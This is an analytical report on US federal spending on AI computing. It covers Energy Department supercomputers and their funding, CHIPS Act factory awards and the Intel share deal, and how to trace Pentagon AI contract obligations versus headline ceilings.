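Prices for the operating machines are rounded contract values, and power figures are roughly what those machines drew in Top500 tests. "Under construction" includes machines on order. The status column gives the last confirmed stage, so Lux and Equinox may already be running.

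Planned dates can be unreliable. Argonne originally expected Aurora in 2018, but Intel dropped the chip meant for it, and the laboratory got a much larger machine five years late. Aurora's contract value may also understate what the hardware cost. Intel took a $300 million charge in its federal business in late 2021, which press reports linked to the delayed machine. If those reports were right, Intel covered a good part of the cost itself.

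A reader may find Frontier listed with roughly 38,000 or 75,000 accelerators, because each of its MI250Xs contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs.

These counts don't measure how much AI work the machines do. Scientists compete for time on them, and use them for simulations of things such as earthquakes and fusion reactors as well as for AI. Requests under the main allocation programme for Argonne and Oak Ridge were three times the available capacity in 2025. At Berkeley, requests are three to ten times capacity. An estimator can include Frontier's chips in an inventory of AI-capable hardware, but would be wrong to assume that an AI project could have all of them for a month.

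### The nuclear weapons agency's computing line

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads, which uses it mainly for classified weapons simulations. Its funding comes from the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme in NNSA's Weapons Activities account, not from ASCR's budget. The programme received roughly $800 million to $900 million a year in the mid-2020s, a little less than ASCR received. Much of that money pays for simulation software and the people who write it.

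The Weapons Activities account as a whole gives a rough guide to computing funds for 2027. The account received $20.4 billion in 2026, and the President requested $27.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). House appropriators proposed $22.1 billion. If a computing line of $850 million grew in proportion to the account, it would reach about $1.1 billion under the request and $920 million under the House bill. These estimates are only placeholders, because the request also covers warheads and factories, which may account for nearly all the growth. The figure to use is the programme's own line in NNSA's volume of the budget.

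NNSA also received $3.9 billion outside the annual bills, from the 2025 reconciliation law. The money is available through fiscal 2029 and includes $115 million for AI. The agency's next machines, Mission and Vision, also come from outside ASCR. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* reported in October 2025 that the agency had chosen Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Nvidia to build them at Los Alamos.

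### The $1.2 billion request for AI supercomputers

In late 2025 the department created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. For 2027, the President requested $1.2 billion for the office, more than for all of ASCR. The office had no earlier appropriation. It oversees the Genesis Mission, an initiative to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform.

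The office's justification, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, refers to "multiple AI supercomputers" at Argonne and Oak Ridge without naming them, but two footnotes make it possible to identify them. One links to an Argonne National Laboratory announcement about Solstice and Equinox, and the other links to a department announcement about Lux and Discovery. Discovery already has its own project in ASCR's budget, which leaves Solstice, Equinox and Lux. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) names the same three machines.

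The budget justification's table of funding by site lists all $1.2 billion under "Washington Headquarters", so a search by laboratory would find none of it.

It is less clear what the money would buy. In one passage, the department says it is for "the acquisition of supercomputers" and for upgrades to equipment and infrastructure, but in another it mentions only "facility operations" for the new machines and infrastructure improvements. Zhang described the request in the second way and added that some of the money would go to quantum computing. If the money is an operating budget, it would not add any chips.

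Based on rough chip prices, the request probably could not buy all three machines. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, Solstice's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting networking or buildings. Equinox's 10,000 would cost $300 million to $400 million, which the request could cover. Either companies will pay for most of Solstice, or the department will need several more years of funding, or Solstice will be smaller or later than announced.

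The department announced Solstice as part of a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* also promised immediate access to Oracle computing that uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the older Hopper generation. This is a third kind of capacity, separate from Solstice and Equinox, and the chips may well be in Oracle's own data centres. Construction of Equinox was to start immediately. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave an estimated delivery date of the first half of 2026 for Equinox and noted that Solstice had none.

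### Congress and the hydrogen money

The administration wants to take the $1.2 billion from funds that the 2021 infrastructure law set aside for "hydrogen hubs", regional projects to produce and use hydrogen. Some of that money may not be readily available. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, the plan would probably also need money from cancelled awards.

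Only some totals include the money, because it is a transfer. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief* gives a headline request of $53.9 billion, which, as Zhang explained, excludes the new office. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* gives $8.38 billion for the offices under the department's science chief, an increase of $116 million. That total must include the $1.2 billion, because the Office of Science request is only $7.14 billion. Without the transfer, funding for those offices would fall by almost $1.1 billion.

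According to the Congressional Research Service, House appropriators left the transfer out of their bill and did not count it as part of the President's request. The President wanted to cut the department's Office of Science by 13 percent, but the bill gives it $8.525 billion, with more for high-performance computing and AI, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy and Water Bill Summary*.

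The committee describes its figure as $125 million above the 2026 "program level", which implies a 2026 level of $8.4 billion. The regular 2026 appropriation was $8.25 billion. The $150 million difference equals the amount the 2025 reconciliation law provided for civilian AI research, so the committee probably included that one-time money in its baseline. The increase over the regular appropriation would be $275 million.

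The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its draft energy and water bill on 12 November. Such a bill can fund the AI office through a new appropriation, which would appear in the funding tables, or by permitting a transfer of the hydrogen money, which would appear in the bill text. An empty row in the tables therefore would not rule out funding for the office.

Meanwhile the office gets nothing under the stopgap law's usual formula, because it had no funding last year and its purchases would be new starts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a December draft, could prolong the wait by extending the stopgap to 19 March 2027. It would include full-year funding bills for Congress's own costs, military construction and veterans, but not for energy.

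Lux and Equinox were due in 2026, before any of this money could have arrived. If they were on time, someone else paid at least the initial costs.

### Lux: who pays, who owns it and who may use it

Lux shows how such an arrangement might work. The Department of Energy (2025) announced it in October 2025 for deployment in early 2026, and credited the short schedule to a "new public-private partnership model." MeriTalk reported that Discovery, announced the same day, follows the traditional procurement route and is due in 2028.

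The $1 billion figure usually quoted covers both machines. Bloomberg Government's *AMD and US Department of Energy Enter $1B AI Partnership* (2025) gives it as the total for the partnership, without dividing it between the machines or between public and private money. Adding the full amount to Oak Ridge's budget line would count the public payments for Discovery twice and treat AMD's contribution as government spending.

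Accounts of who pays for Lux differ. 3DTested's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, a second-hand account of a Reuters report, says that Oak Ridge hosts the machines, the companies pay for hardware and software, and both sides share the computing. That account must be incomplete for Discovery, which has public funding through OLCF-6. It is more plausible for Lux, although the department's request for money to acquire supercomputers suggests that taxpayers may also pay for some of Lux's hardware.

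Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on these systems, understands the deal differently. He writes that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory at a price that recovers costs, though he presents this as his understanding and not as a published term of the contract. AMD would then be the laboratory's customer, the reverse of an ordinary cloud contract. Both accounts could be partly right, for instance if AMD supplied the hardware at a discount and then paid for its share of the running time.

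| Question | Best public answer |
|---|---|
| Who houses Lux? | Oak Ridge, which presumably also supplies the electricity |
| Who pays for it? | Probably AMD and its partners in part; the department has requested public money for the new machines |
| Who owns it? | Unclear; selling time to AMD would suggest that the laboratory controls the machine, but not necessarily that it has title |
| Who may use it? | The department's researchers and, on both accounts, industry; the split is unclear |

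These gaps affect any count of government computing. Suppose Lux had 10,000 accelerators and AMD used 40 percent of its computing time. A count by ownership would credit the government with either 10,000 accelerators or none. A count by use would credit it with the equivalent of 6,000, regardless of who owned the machine. The count by use is a better measure of what government researchers can do, but it requires a figure for the companies' share.

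The terms can also change after the announcement. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described Lux as using Oracle's cloud infrastructure, and AMD listed Oracle as one of four co-developers. According to Lockwood, references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. An early description may therefore be wrong about a partner, and perhaps about who provides part of the system.

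### Other money for the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has no single budget line, and most of its money so far has come from existing programmes. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, traces that money to the Office of Science's regular appropriations and to funds that laboratories may spend on research they choose. The 2025 reconciliation law added the $150 million for civilian AI work and NNSA's $115 million.

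Announcements of awards make the total look larger and more certain than it is. FedScoop reported $320 million of investments in December 2025 and a later call for proposals worth at least $293 million. In October 2026 the department announced $159 million in "phase II" project awards (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). These awards may have come from the earlier call, so adding all three figures could count some money twice. Project awards also pay largely for research teams, who may use machines already paid for through other budget lines.

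The Department of Energy's *DOE FY 2027 Volume 2 Crosscuts* collects AI figures from across the department's offices. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept. of Energy Budget Request* puts the 2027 total at $1.97 billion, up 122 percent, which implies about $890 million in 2026. Without the new office's $1.2 billion, the 2027 request is about $770 million, 13 percent less than in 2026. Some of that drop is probably money moving elsewhere in the budget, since ASCR is shifting some of its research into a department-wide AI initiative. Still, if Congress rejects the hydrogen transfer and accepts the rest of the request, the department's AI spending would fall, even though the full request shows it more than doubling.

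### The National Science Foundation's shared resource

University researchers can also get computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot mainly shares existing capacity. Government agencies contribute time on their machines, including an AI test facility at Argonne, and companies donate cloud credits, computing and software. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits.

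The foundation's budget does not show the donated part, and a donor may value its own credits well above what the computing costs to provide. The Argonne time comes from hardware that ASCR already pays for, so an estimator should not add it again. In 2023, a federal task force had proposed a much larger effort, at $2.6 billion over six years, but this was a recommendation and should not be counted as computing that researchers can use.

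## The CHIPS Act: what money for chip factories says about computing

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry. Congress has appropriated this money, which exceeds the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure. Most of it goes to companies that build chip factories, and much of the rest pays for research on making chips. The Act has no programme for buying AI computers for the government, so its total does not belong in an estimate of government computing.

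### What is in the $52.7 billion

| Part | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing incentives | $39.0 billion | Grants and loans for chip factories and their suppliers |
| Commerce Department research | $11.0 billion | Better ways to make and package chips |
| Defence fund | $2.0 billion | Moving military chip designs from the laboratory into production |
| International fund | $0.5 billion | Work with allies on supply chains and telecommunications |
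| Workforce fund | $0.2 billion | Training |
| Total | $52.7 billion | |

The first two rows make up the $50 billion CHIPS for America Fund, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The three smaller funds appear in the Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The defence fund's $2 billion is spread over five years, according to *The road ahead for the CHIPS and Science Act* from SPIE, the professional society for optics.

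A Senate Commerce Committee summary gives a higher total, $54.2 billion, because it includes $1.5 billion for wireless networks. Press reports in 2022 put the cost at nearly $300 billion, but Federal Budget IQ's *CHIPS and Science Act* notes that this figure includes authorizations for scientific research as well as appropriations.

Congress later set aside $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to give the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies a secure supply of advanced chips. That leaves the Commerce Department $35.5 billion for factory incentives, before administrative costs and some smaller deductions. It may use up to $6 billion to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, because the appropriation has to cover only their expected cost to the government, mainly from defaults. Adding a $5 billion loan to a $5 billion grant therefore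 overstates what the government expects to spend.

### From preliminary terms to payment

Commerce first signs nonbinding preliminary terms with a company. It then examines the company's finances and plans before negotiating a final award, which can differ from the preliminary amount. For example, Samsung's preliminary terms offered up to $6.4 billion, but its final award was $4.7 billion.

Some companies with preliminary terms never get a final award. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed 12 companies that had preliminary terms but no final award. Those terms totaled about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed. By mid-July, two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had final awards.

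Even after a final award, the company normally pays for the work itself, and Commerce reimburses it after each milestone, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of dates. Missing a milestone's "anticipated" date carries no penalty, but a company that misses the later "due" date loses the payment for that milestone. If the company has not finished the whole project by the "clawback" date, Commerce may demand back the money it has paid.

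| Stage of the factory incentives | Latest amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Available, excluding Secure Enclave | $35.5 billion | – |
| Awarded as direct funding | $31.7 billion to 24 companies | 15 July 2026 |
| Awarded as loans | $6.8 billion to three companies | 15 July 2026 |
| Obligated | No separate figure from GAO | – |
| Paid | $13.1 billion | April 2026 |

A signed award is normally an obligation, so $31.7 billion is a reasonable substitute for the missing figure on direct funding. The records of individual awards on USAspending.gov would be a better source.

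The payments rose from $6 billion in July 2025 to $13.1 billion nine months later. Of that $7.1 billion increase, $5.7 billion was a single payment to Intel, which Commerce made after dropping Intel's milestones, so most of the increase isn't evidence that factory construction sped up. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion by April 2026, or 22 percent. The other companies had completed 24 milestones and had 125 left. Nine of those were past their anticipated dates, but none was past its due date.

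The research money has moved more slowly still. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national semiconductor centre. GAO put spending at $507 million, about 5 percent of the appropriation. Commerce has since started making awards to individual companies, the first three totalling $900 million. It also has preliminary agreements worth about $2 billion for quantum computing. In October 2026 Commerce announced final awards of up to $389 million to four companies for research on power semiconductors, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

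A count of government AI computing could easily include one of the new research awards by mistake. SandboxAQ is to receive $500 million to use AI to develop chipmaking materials. The company may well spend some of that on computing, but it would be for the company's own research.

### Which factories make parts for AI accelerators

An AI accelerator needs a logic chip to do the arithmetic, stacks of fast memory to supply it with data, and advanced packaging to join the two. The table lists the largest recipients by direct funding, with amounts from GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025).

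| Company | Direct funding | Loans | What the funded sites make or will make | Use in AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | – | Leading-edge logic in Arizona, Ohio and Oregon; packaging in New Mexico | Possible, depending on customers |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion | Leading-edge logic at three plants in Phoenix | Yes, the main processor |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | – | Leading-edge memory in Idaho and New York; older types in Virginia | Yes, memory |
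| Samsung | $4.7 billion | – | Leading-edge logic in Taylor, Texas; older types in Austin | Possible, depending on customers |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | – | Analog and other mature chips in Texas and Utah | No, only supporting parts |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | – | Current and mature chips in New York and Vermont | No, only supporting parts |
| SK hynix | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Packaging of stacked memory in Indiana | Yes, memory |
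| Amkor | $0.4 billion | – | Packaging in Arizona | Yes, final packaging |

About 59 percent of the award money in early 2025 was for leading-edge logic and 20 percent for leading-edge memory, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only part of that money supports AI chips, because phones and laptops use leading-edge chips too. A factory may also switch between customers as demand changes.

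Some opening dates have moved earlier and others later. TSMC has reportedly brought forward mass production at its second Phoenix plant from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips. Micron has delayed its first New York plant from 2028 to 2030, and Amkor has delayed its packaging plant from 2027 to 2028. Intel has delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 and said in 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

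### Intel: one sum under three names

In November 2024 Commerce awarded Intel $7.865 billion for its factories. Intel was also due about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program that the Defense Department oversees but Congress funded from Commerce's $39 billion. By August 2025 Commerce had paid $2.2 billion of the factory award.

That month the government agreed to pay the rest in return for shares. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors dated 22 August, Intel would receive the remaining $5.695 billion of its factory award and $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a total of $8.87 billion. The government would get up to 433.3 million shares, equal to 9.9 percent of the company at the time.

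Intel's press release called this an $8.9 billion investment and added the $2.2 billion already paid to reach "a total investment of $11.1 billion". (The unrounded figures come to $11.04 billion.)

| Money | First appearance | Second appearance | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.170 billion | Factory award | Part of the "$11.1 billion" investment | Yes, before the share deal |
| $5.695 billion | Factory award | Purchase of 274.6 million shares | Yes, in August 2025 |
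| $3.175 billion | Secure Enclave, a defence programme | Purchase of up to 158.7 million shares | About $0.2 billion by March 2026 |
| $11.04 billion | | | About $8.1 billion |

The correct total for Intel is $11.04 billion. Adding up the three separately announced amounts (the $7.9 billion award, the $3.2 billion defence programme and the $8.9 billion investment) gives about $20 billion because it counts the investment twice, as that money came entirely from the other two. An estimator can avoid this error by following the cash from its appropriation to Intel and recording the shares separately, as something the government received in return. All of this money came from the $39 billion, so it should not be added to the Act's total either.

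The payments in the last row have to be calculated from the shares. Intel placed the Secure Enclave shares with a third party, in escrow, and one is released for every $20 Intel receives from the programme. Intel (2026) reported that 149 million of the original 158.7 million shares were still in escrow at the end of March. The roughly 10 million released represent about $200 million in payments, leaving almost $3 billion unpaid.

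GAO valued the government's stake at $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, when Intel's shares closed at $102.99, but that figure covers all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow. If the number in escrow had not changed since March, the shares already released to the government would have been worth about $29 billion. The government would eventually get half of any shares left in escrow even if Intel received no more Secure Enclave money, and Intel would cancel the other half. The 9.9 percent figure is also out of date. Intel (2026) reported 5,044 million shares outstanding in July, which would make the full holding no more than about 8.6 percent.

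The rise in Intel's share price is not government spending, and it does not change how many chips the government can use. The stake also gives the government no say in what Intel makes, because the government has no seat on the board and must, with limited exceptions, vote as the board recommends.

The deal also made Intel's factories harder to track. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August reported that the government had removed the remaining milestones and the requirement to share some of the profits. Commerce now treats an Intel project as complete once the company has spent enough on eligible costs. By that test, all six projects were complete in August 2025, including the Ohio factory, which was still under construction in June 2026.

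### Other changes to awards and shareholdings

President Trump urged Congress in March 2025 to scrap the Act. Congress did not, but the Commerce Department set out to renegotiate the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that an award of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the existing levels. TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4 percent by promising to invest more of their own money. Neither gave up any federal money, and Micron's award rose by $275 million, so a lower percentage does not show that an award was cut.

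Commerce now also asks some new recipients for shares. USA Rare Earth gave Commerce shares valued at $277 million in return for the same amount of direct funding, and gave it rights to buy more shares in connection with a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements, affiliates of Crucible Metals and the three companies with the new research awards also gave equity. GAO found one existing award besides Intel's that Commerce had amended to include a right to buy shares, but it could not name the company because the terms are confidential.

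These newer awards have less to do with AI computing than the original ones. Commerce awarded $765 million in direct funding for nine projects between August 2025 and mid-July 2026. About 70 percent of it went to rare earths, magnets and metal refining, and the rest to power semiconductors.

### The tax credit

Companies that build chip factories can also claim the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which was originally worth 25 percent of qualifying investment. The 2025 reconciliation law raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. Construction must begin by the end of 2026, but a company that meets the deadline for a factory may keep claiming the credit on that factory for years.

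The credit can be worth more than the award. Samsung expected to invest $37 billion in Texas, and its $4.7 billion award covers 12.8 percent of that. If the whole investment qualified at 35 percent, the credit would be about $13 billion. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) describes the two subsidies as together reducing a cost gap of up to 40 percent between the United States and foreign producers of leading-edge chips.

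Companies claim this money through their tax returns, so no annual appropriation includes it. They can receive cash if the credit is larger than the tax they owe. Federal Budget IQ put the original credit's cost at $24.3 billion over five years. McKinsey's *The CHIPS and Science Act* (2022) gives about $24 billion and lists the Congressional Budget Office's estimate among its sources.

The cost now looks likely to be higher. Raising the rate from 25 to 35 percent would increase the original $24.3 billion estimate to about $34 billion if all the same investment qualified at the new rate. This is a rough figure because some factories entered service before 2026 and the higher rate may encourage companies to build more. Intel's accounts also suggest that the original estimate was low. In March 2026 the company had about $8.5 billion in tax receivables, mainly from this credit, which is more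 than a third of the original estimate for the whole industry. Official figures on the higher rate should be in the Joint Committee on Taxation's estimate for the 2025 law and the Treasury's annual tables of tax expenditures.

### Testing the Act as a measure of AI computing

The government receives no accelerators under the CHIPS Act's factory awards, so agencies have to buy chips like any other customer. Treating the Act's $52.7 billion as spending on government AI computing would therefore produce a large overestimate. At $35,000 each, the middle of the price range that Nvidia's chief executive gave for a Blackwell chip, that sum would buy about 1.5 million accelerators, 15 times as many as the Energy Department has announced for Solstice, its largest planned machine.

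The best argument for a closer connection is that some companies made promises to the Defense Department in return for their awards, such as priority access to critical technologies, an example GAO gives. In a shortage, priority access could determine whether the Pentagon gets its chips this year or next. But the Pentagon would still have to pay for the chips, and the purchase would appear in its own budget.

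The awards are more useful for judging where future chips might come from. Commerce estimates that the projects will raise the US share of world production of leading-edge logic chips from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. If so, agencies would have a better chance of buying accelerators whose main processor was made in an American factory. The US share of accelerator production could still differ from 20 percent, because the logic factories will also serve other markets and each accelerator also needs memory and packaging. If American packaging plants open late, for example, companies may have to send chips made in Arizona to Asia to be packaged.

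The awards also cannot be converted into factory output. They covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of each project's expected investment, with a median of 14.2 percent. Two identical factories could therefore have received very different awards, and part of a factory might have gone ahead even without a subsidy.

Secure Enclave is better evidence of what the government itself wants. Congress probably reserved $3.5 billion for secure production because defence and intelligence agencies expected to need advanced chips that they could not safely get from ordinary suppliers. But we cannot tell from the amount how many chips they need or what they are for. Leading-edge chips can go into radar and communications equipment as well as data centres. Even if all of them were for AI, the $3.5 billion would pay for a secure place to make them, and the agencies' orders for finished chips could be in classified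 budgets.

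## Reading contract awards for defence AI and cloud computing

Most unclassified orders for computing leave a public contract record, but the headline amount can be far more than the government has committed to spend. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each, or $800 million in all. It committed just under $8 million when it signed the four agreements.

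### Where an award appears

| Record | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's daily contract announcements | Company, purpose, full value, type of money, amount obligated at signing | Awards below $7.5 million |
| Federal procurement database, now on the contracting website SAM.gov | Each award, order and later change, with a product code | Classified awards; defence records less than 90 days old |
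| USAspending.gov | Total obligations, payments for many awards, links between a contract and its orders | Other transaction agreements; the same recent defence records |
| Agency notices | Requests for bids, descriptions of the work, press releases | Usually, what the agency went on to order |

The Pentagon's daily contract announcements are the easiest place to start. ClearanceJobs' *DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7.5 MILLION AND ABOVE* (2025) reprints one day's list. The threshold in the title applies to an award's full value, so the list includes OpenAI's agreement even though the Pentagon had committed only $2 million to it.

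Searching the announcements for "artificial intelligence" is a poor way to find spending on computing. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which lists the OpenAI contract, also lists a $22.8 million consulting contract to support AI applications in contract administration. The Pentagon obligated $5.8 million to the consultants that day, nearly three times what it obligated to OpenAI.

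The procurement database is more complete but has become harder to use. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that the database's old public website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov in late February 2026, and that readers now need a government login to see the records. Commercial services such as HigherGov publish copies, but a copy may be months old, so an estimator should record its date.

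The 90-day delay for defence records matters most in autumn. On 5 December 2026, a reader could see only the orders the Pentagon signed by about 6 September. Agencies tend to sign many orders in the last weeks of the fiscal year, before their one-year money expires, so a total for fiscal 2026 will be too low until at least the end of December.

Agency notices sometimes have the physical detail that the databases lack. A request for bids may specify how many accelerators or hours of use an office wants. The office can still change or cancel the request before it buys, so the estimator has to match the notice to a signed order.

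### Tracing an award step by step

The quickest way to search these records is by award number. OpenAI's is HQ0883-25-9-0012, which the databases write without hyphens. The first six characters identify the contracting office, the next two give the fiscal year, and the one after that identifies the type of award. In Pentagon numbers, D usually means a parent contract under which offices place orders, F means an order, and C means a stand-alone contract. The 9 in OpenAI's number means an other transaction agreement, a contract outside the usual procurement rules that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes.

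Without a number, a reader can search by company name, but this fails surprisingly often because companies sign through subsidiaries such as Google Public Sector LLC. A search for "xAI" would miss its 2025 award, which the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists under AIQ Phase LLC. The link to xAI is a safe inference, because a press release from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), named the four companies on the same day, and the other three appear in the notices under recognisable names.

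Resellers are a bigger problem. Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* advertises Google's Gemini to agencies and directs price enquiries to Carahsoft, a reseller. When an agency buys Gemini this way, the database may list Carahsoft as the recipient and mention Google only in the description or not at all. The estimator should therefore also search for product names and the large resellers.

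Contractors must also report many of their payments to subcontractors, which should reveal the companies behind a reseller. These reports are not reliable enough to use alone. Poulson describes two false $1 payments to OpenAI that a security researcher inserted to demonstrate a flaw, and an earlier fake entry in which Palantir paid itself $1 billion.

Product codes can narrow a search, but officials choose them based on the main purpose of a purchase. All four 2025 awards have code DA10, for software delivered as a service. A search limited to DB10, the code for rented computing, would miss all four, even if part of the money went to running models on rented chips.

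The last step is to check whether the award has a parent contract. On USAspending.gov, a parent contract's page lists its orders, and the obligations are normally recorded on those orders. The parent's ceiling only limits what can be ordered, so adding it to the value of the orders counts the same money twice.

Some ceilings also cover several companies. ClearanceJobs' list includes 11 contracts from the Navy's facilities command in Hawaii with a combined maximum of $8 billion. Recording $8 billion for each company would give $88 billion. The Navy had obligated $3,000 to each, or $33,000 in total.

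Later changes to an order can also lead to double counting. Suppose a laboratory places a $30 million order, adds $5 million and then cancels $2 million, so that it has obligated $33 million. The transaction files on USAspending.gov list each change in one column, "federal_action_obligation", and the running total in another. The first column would contain 30, 5 and −2, which add up to the correct $33 million. The second would contain 30, 35 and 33, and adding those would give $98 million. The site lists outlays separately, where it has them.

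### The four $200 million awards

The Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025 and the other three in July. The notices are nearly identical. Each company would develop prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" for military and office work, using research and development money.

| Company | Name on the award | Announced ceiling | Obligated at signing | Maximum value in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
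| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 (June 2026) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (October 2025) |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (October 2025) |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (October 2025) |

The last column comes from HigherGov's copies of the federal records for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For the maximum value, the Pentagon entered only the amount it had obligated, not the announced $200 million. The announcement and the database therefore differ by a factor of 100, though they appear to report the same quantity.

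According to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, each agreement had a floor of $2 million and a ceiling of $200 million, and the payout would depend on how the partnership went. Defence contracts commonly have a large gap between the ceiling and the amount obligated. On the same day as OpenAI's award, the Air Force announced a $2.18 billion ceiling for new cockpit electronics and obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's work was due to finish in about a year, while other large technology contracts spread their headline totals over as much as a decade.

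Of the four awards, only OpenAI's has a usable record of what happened afterwards. By June 2026, a year after signing, the recorded maximum had risen by $1 and the end date had moved to June 2027. Total obligations were still about $2.0 million.

But the work had grown considerably. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the outlet sued to obtain. Later versions of the agreements add products and services for the Pentagon, but their descriptions are blacked out. One amendment, dated 27 February 2026, put OpenAI's models on classified networks and provided for company engineers to work alongside military units.

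That amendment was more than 90 days old by June, so the usual delay does not explain why the database shows no new money for it. The original $2 million may have covered the extra work, or OpenAI may have done it at its own expense, hoping for larger orders. The Pentagon could also have paid through another agreement or reported the change late. An estimator should enter $2.0 million as the recorded amount and note that it may be too low.

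Contract documents also need checking, because an unsigned amendment is weak evidence of what an agency bought, including any quantities or prices in it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concerns a contract amendment with a clause calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation, and OpenAI said it was a draft.

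We can't calculate how much of the $8 million was for computing, because the database puts everything under one software code. The papers describe plenty of work by people, including briefings, seminars, tabletop exercises and forecasts of AI risks. The companies also had to supply their models, which use computing whenever someone runs them. Google's award could include more direct access to hardware, since TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, as part of the offer. The upper limit is small anyway, since $2 million would rent about 76 accelerators for a year at an assumed $3 an hour each.

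In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training", the company's larger known award by money obligated. HigherGov's copy shows all $3.5 million as obligated. The award was too small for the daily announcements and, according to Poulson, exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov because it was an other transaction agreement. Someone searching only those two sources, the most convenient ones, would have found OpenAI's award with the $200 million headline value but missed this one, which obligated 75 percent more. The Cyber Command agreement's product code, U012, is for teaching people to use information technology, so "training" here probably doesn't mean training a model.

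### Anthropic's unused ceiling

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to end its work with Anthropic. The company wanted contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk.

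Fortune (2026) wrote that the administration had cancelled "a $200 million contract". Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) more precisely put the value at "up to" $200 million. Anthropic had described the award as a two-year agreement with a $200 million ceiling. The October 2025 record shows $2.0 million obligated, so the Pentagon could still order up to $198 million more but had not promised to.

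That copy is too old to rule out later orders, although the dispute left only about four months for them. In September 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest was due to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal judge overturned one designation in August, but Reuters reported on 25 September that the company was still shut out of military contracts (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon almost certainly never ordered most of the $198 million in work. That money was never set aside for Anthropic, so not ordering the work neither saved the Pentagon money nor freed any for a competitor.

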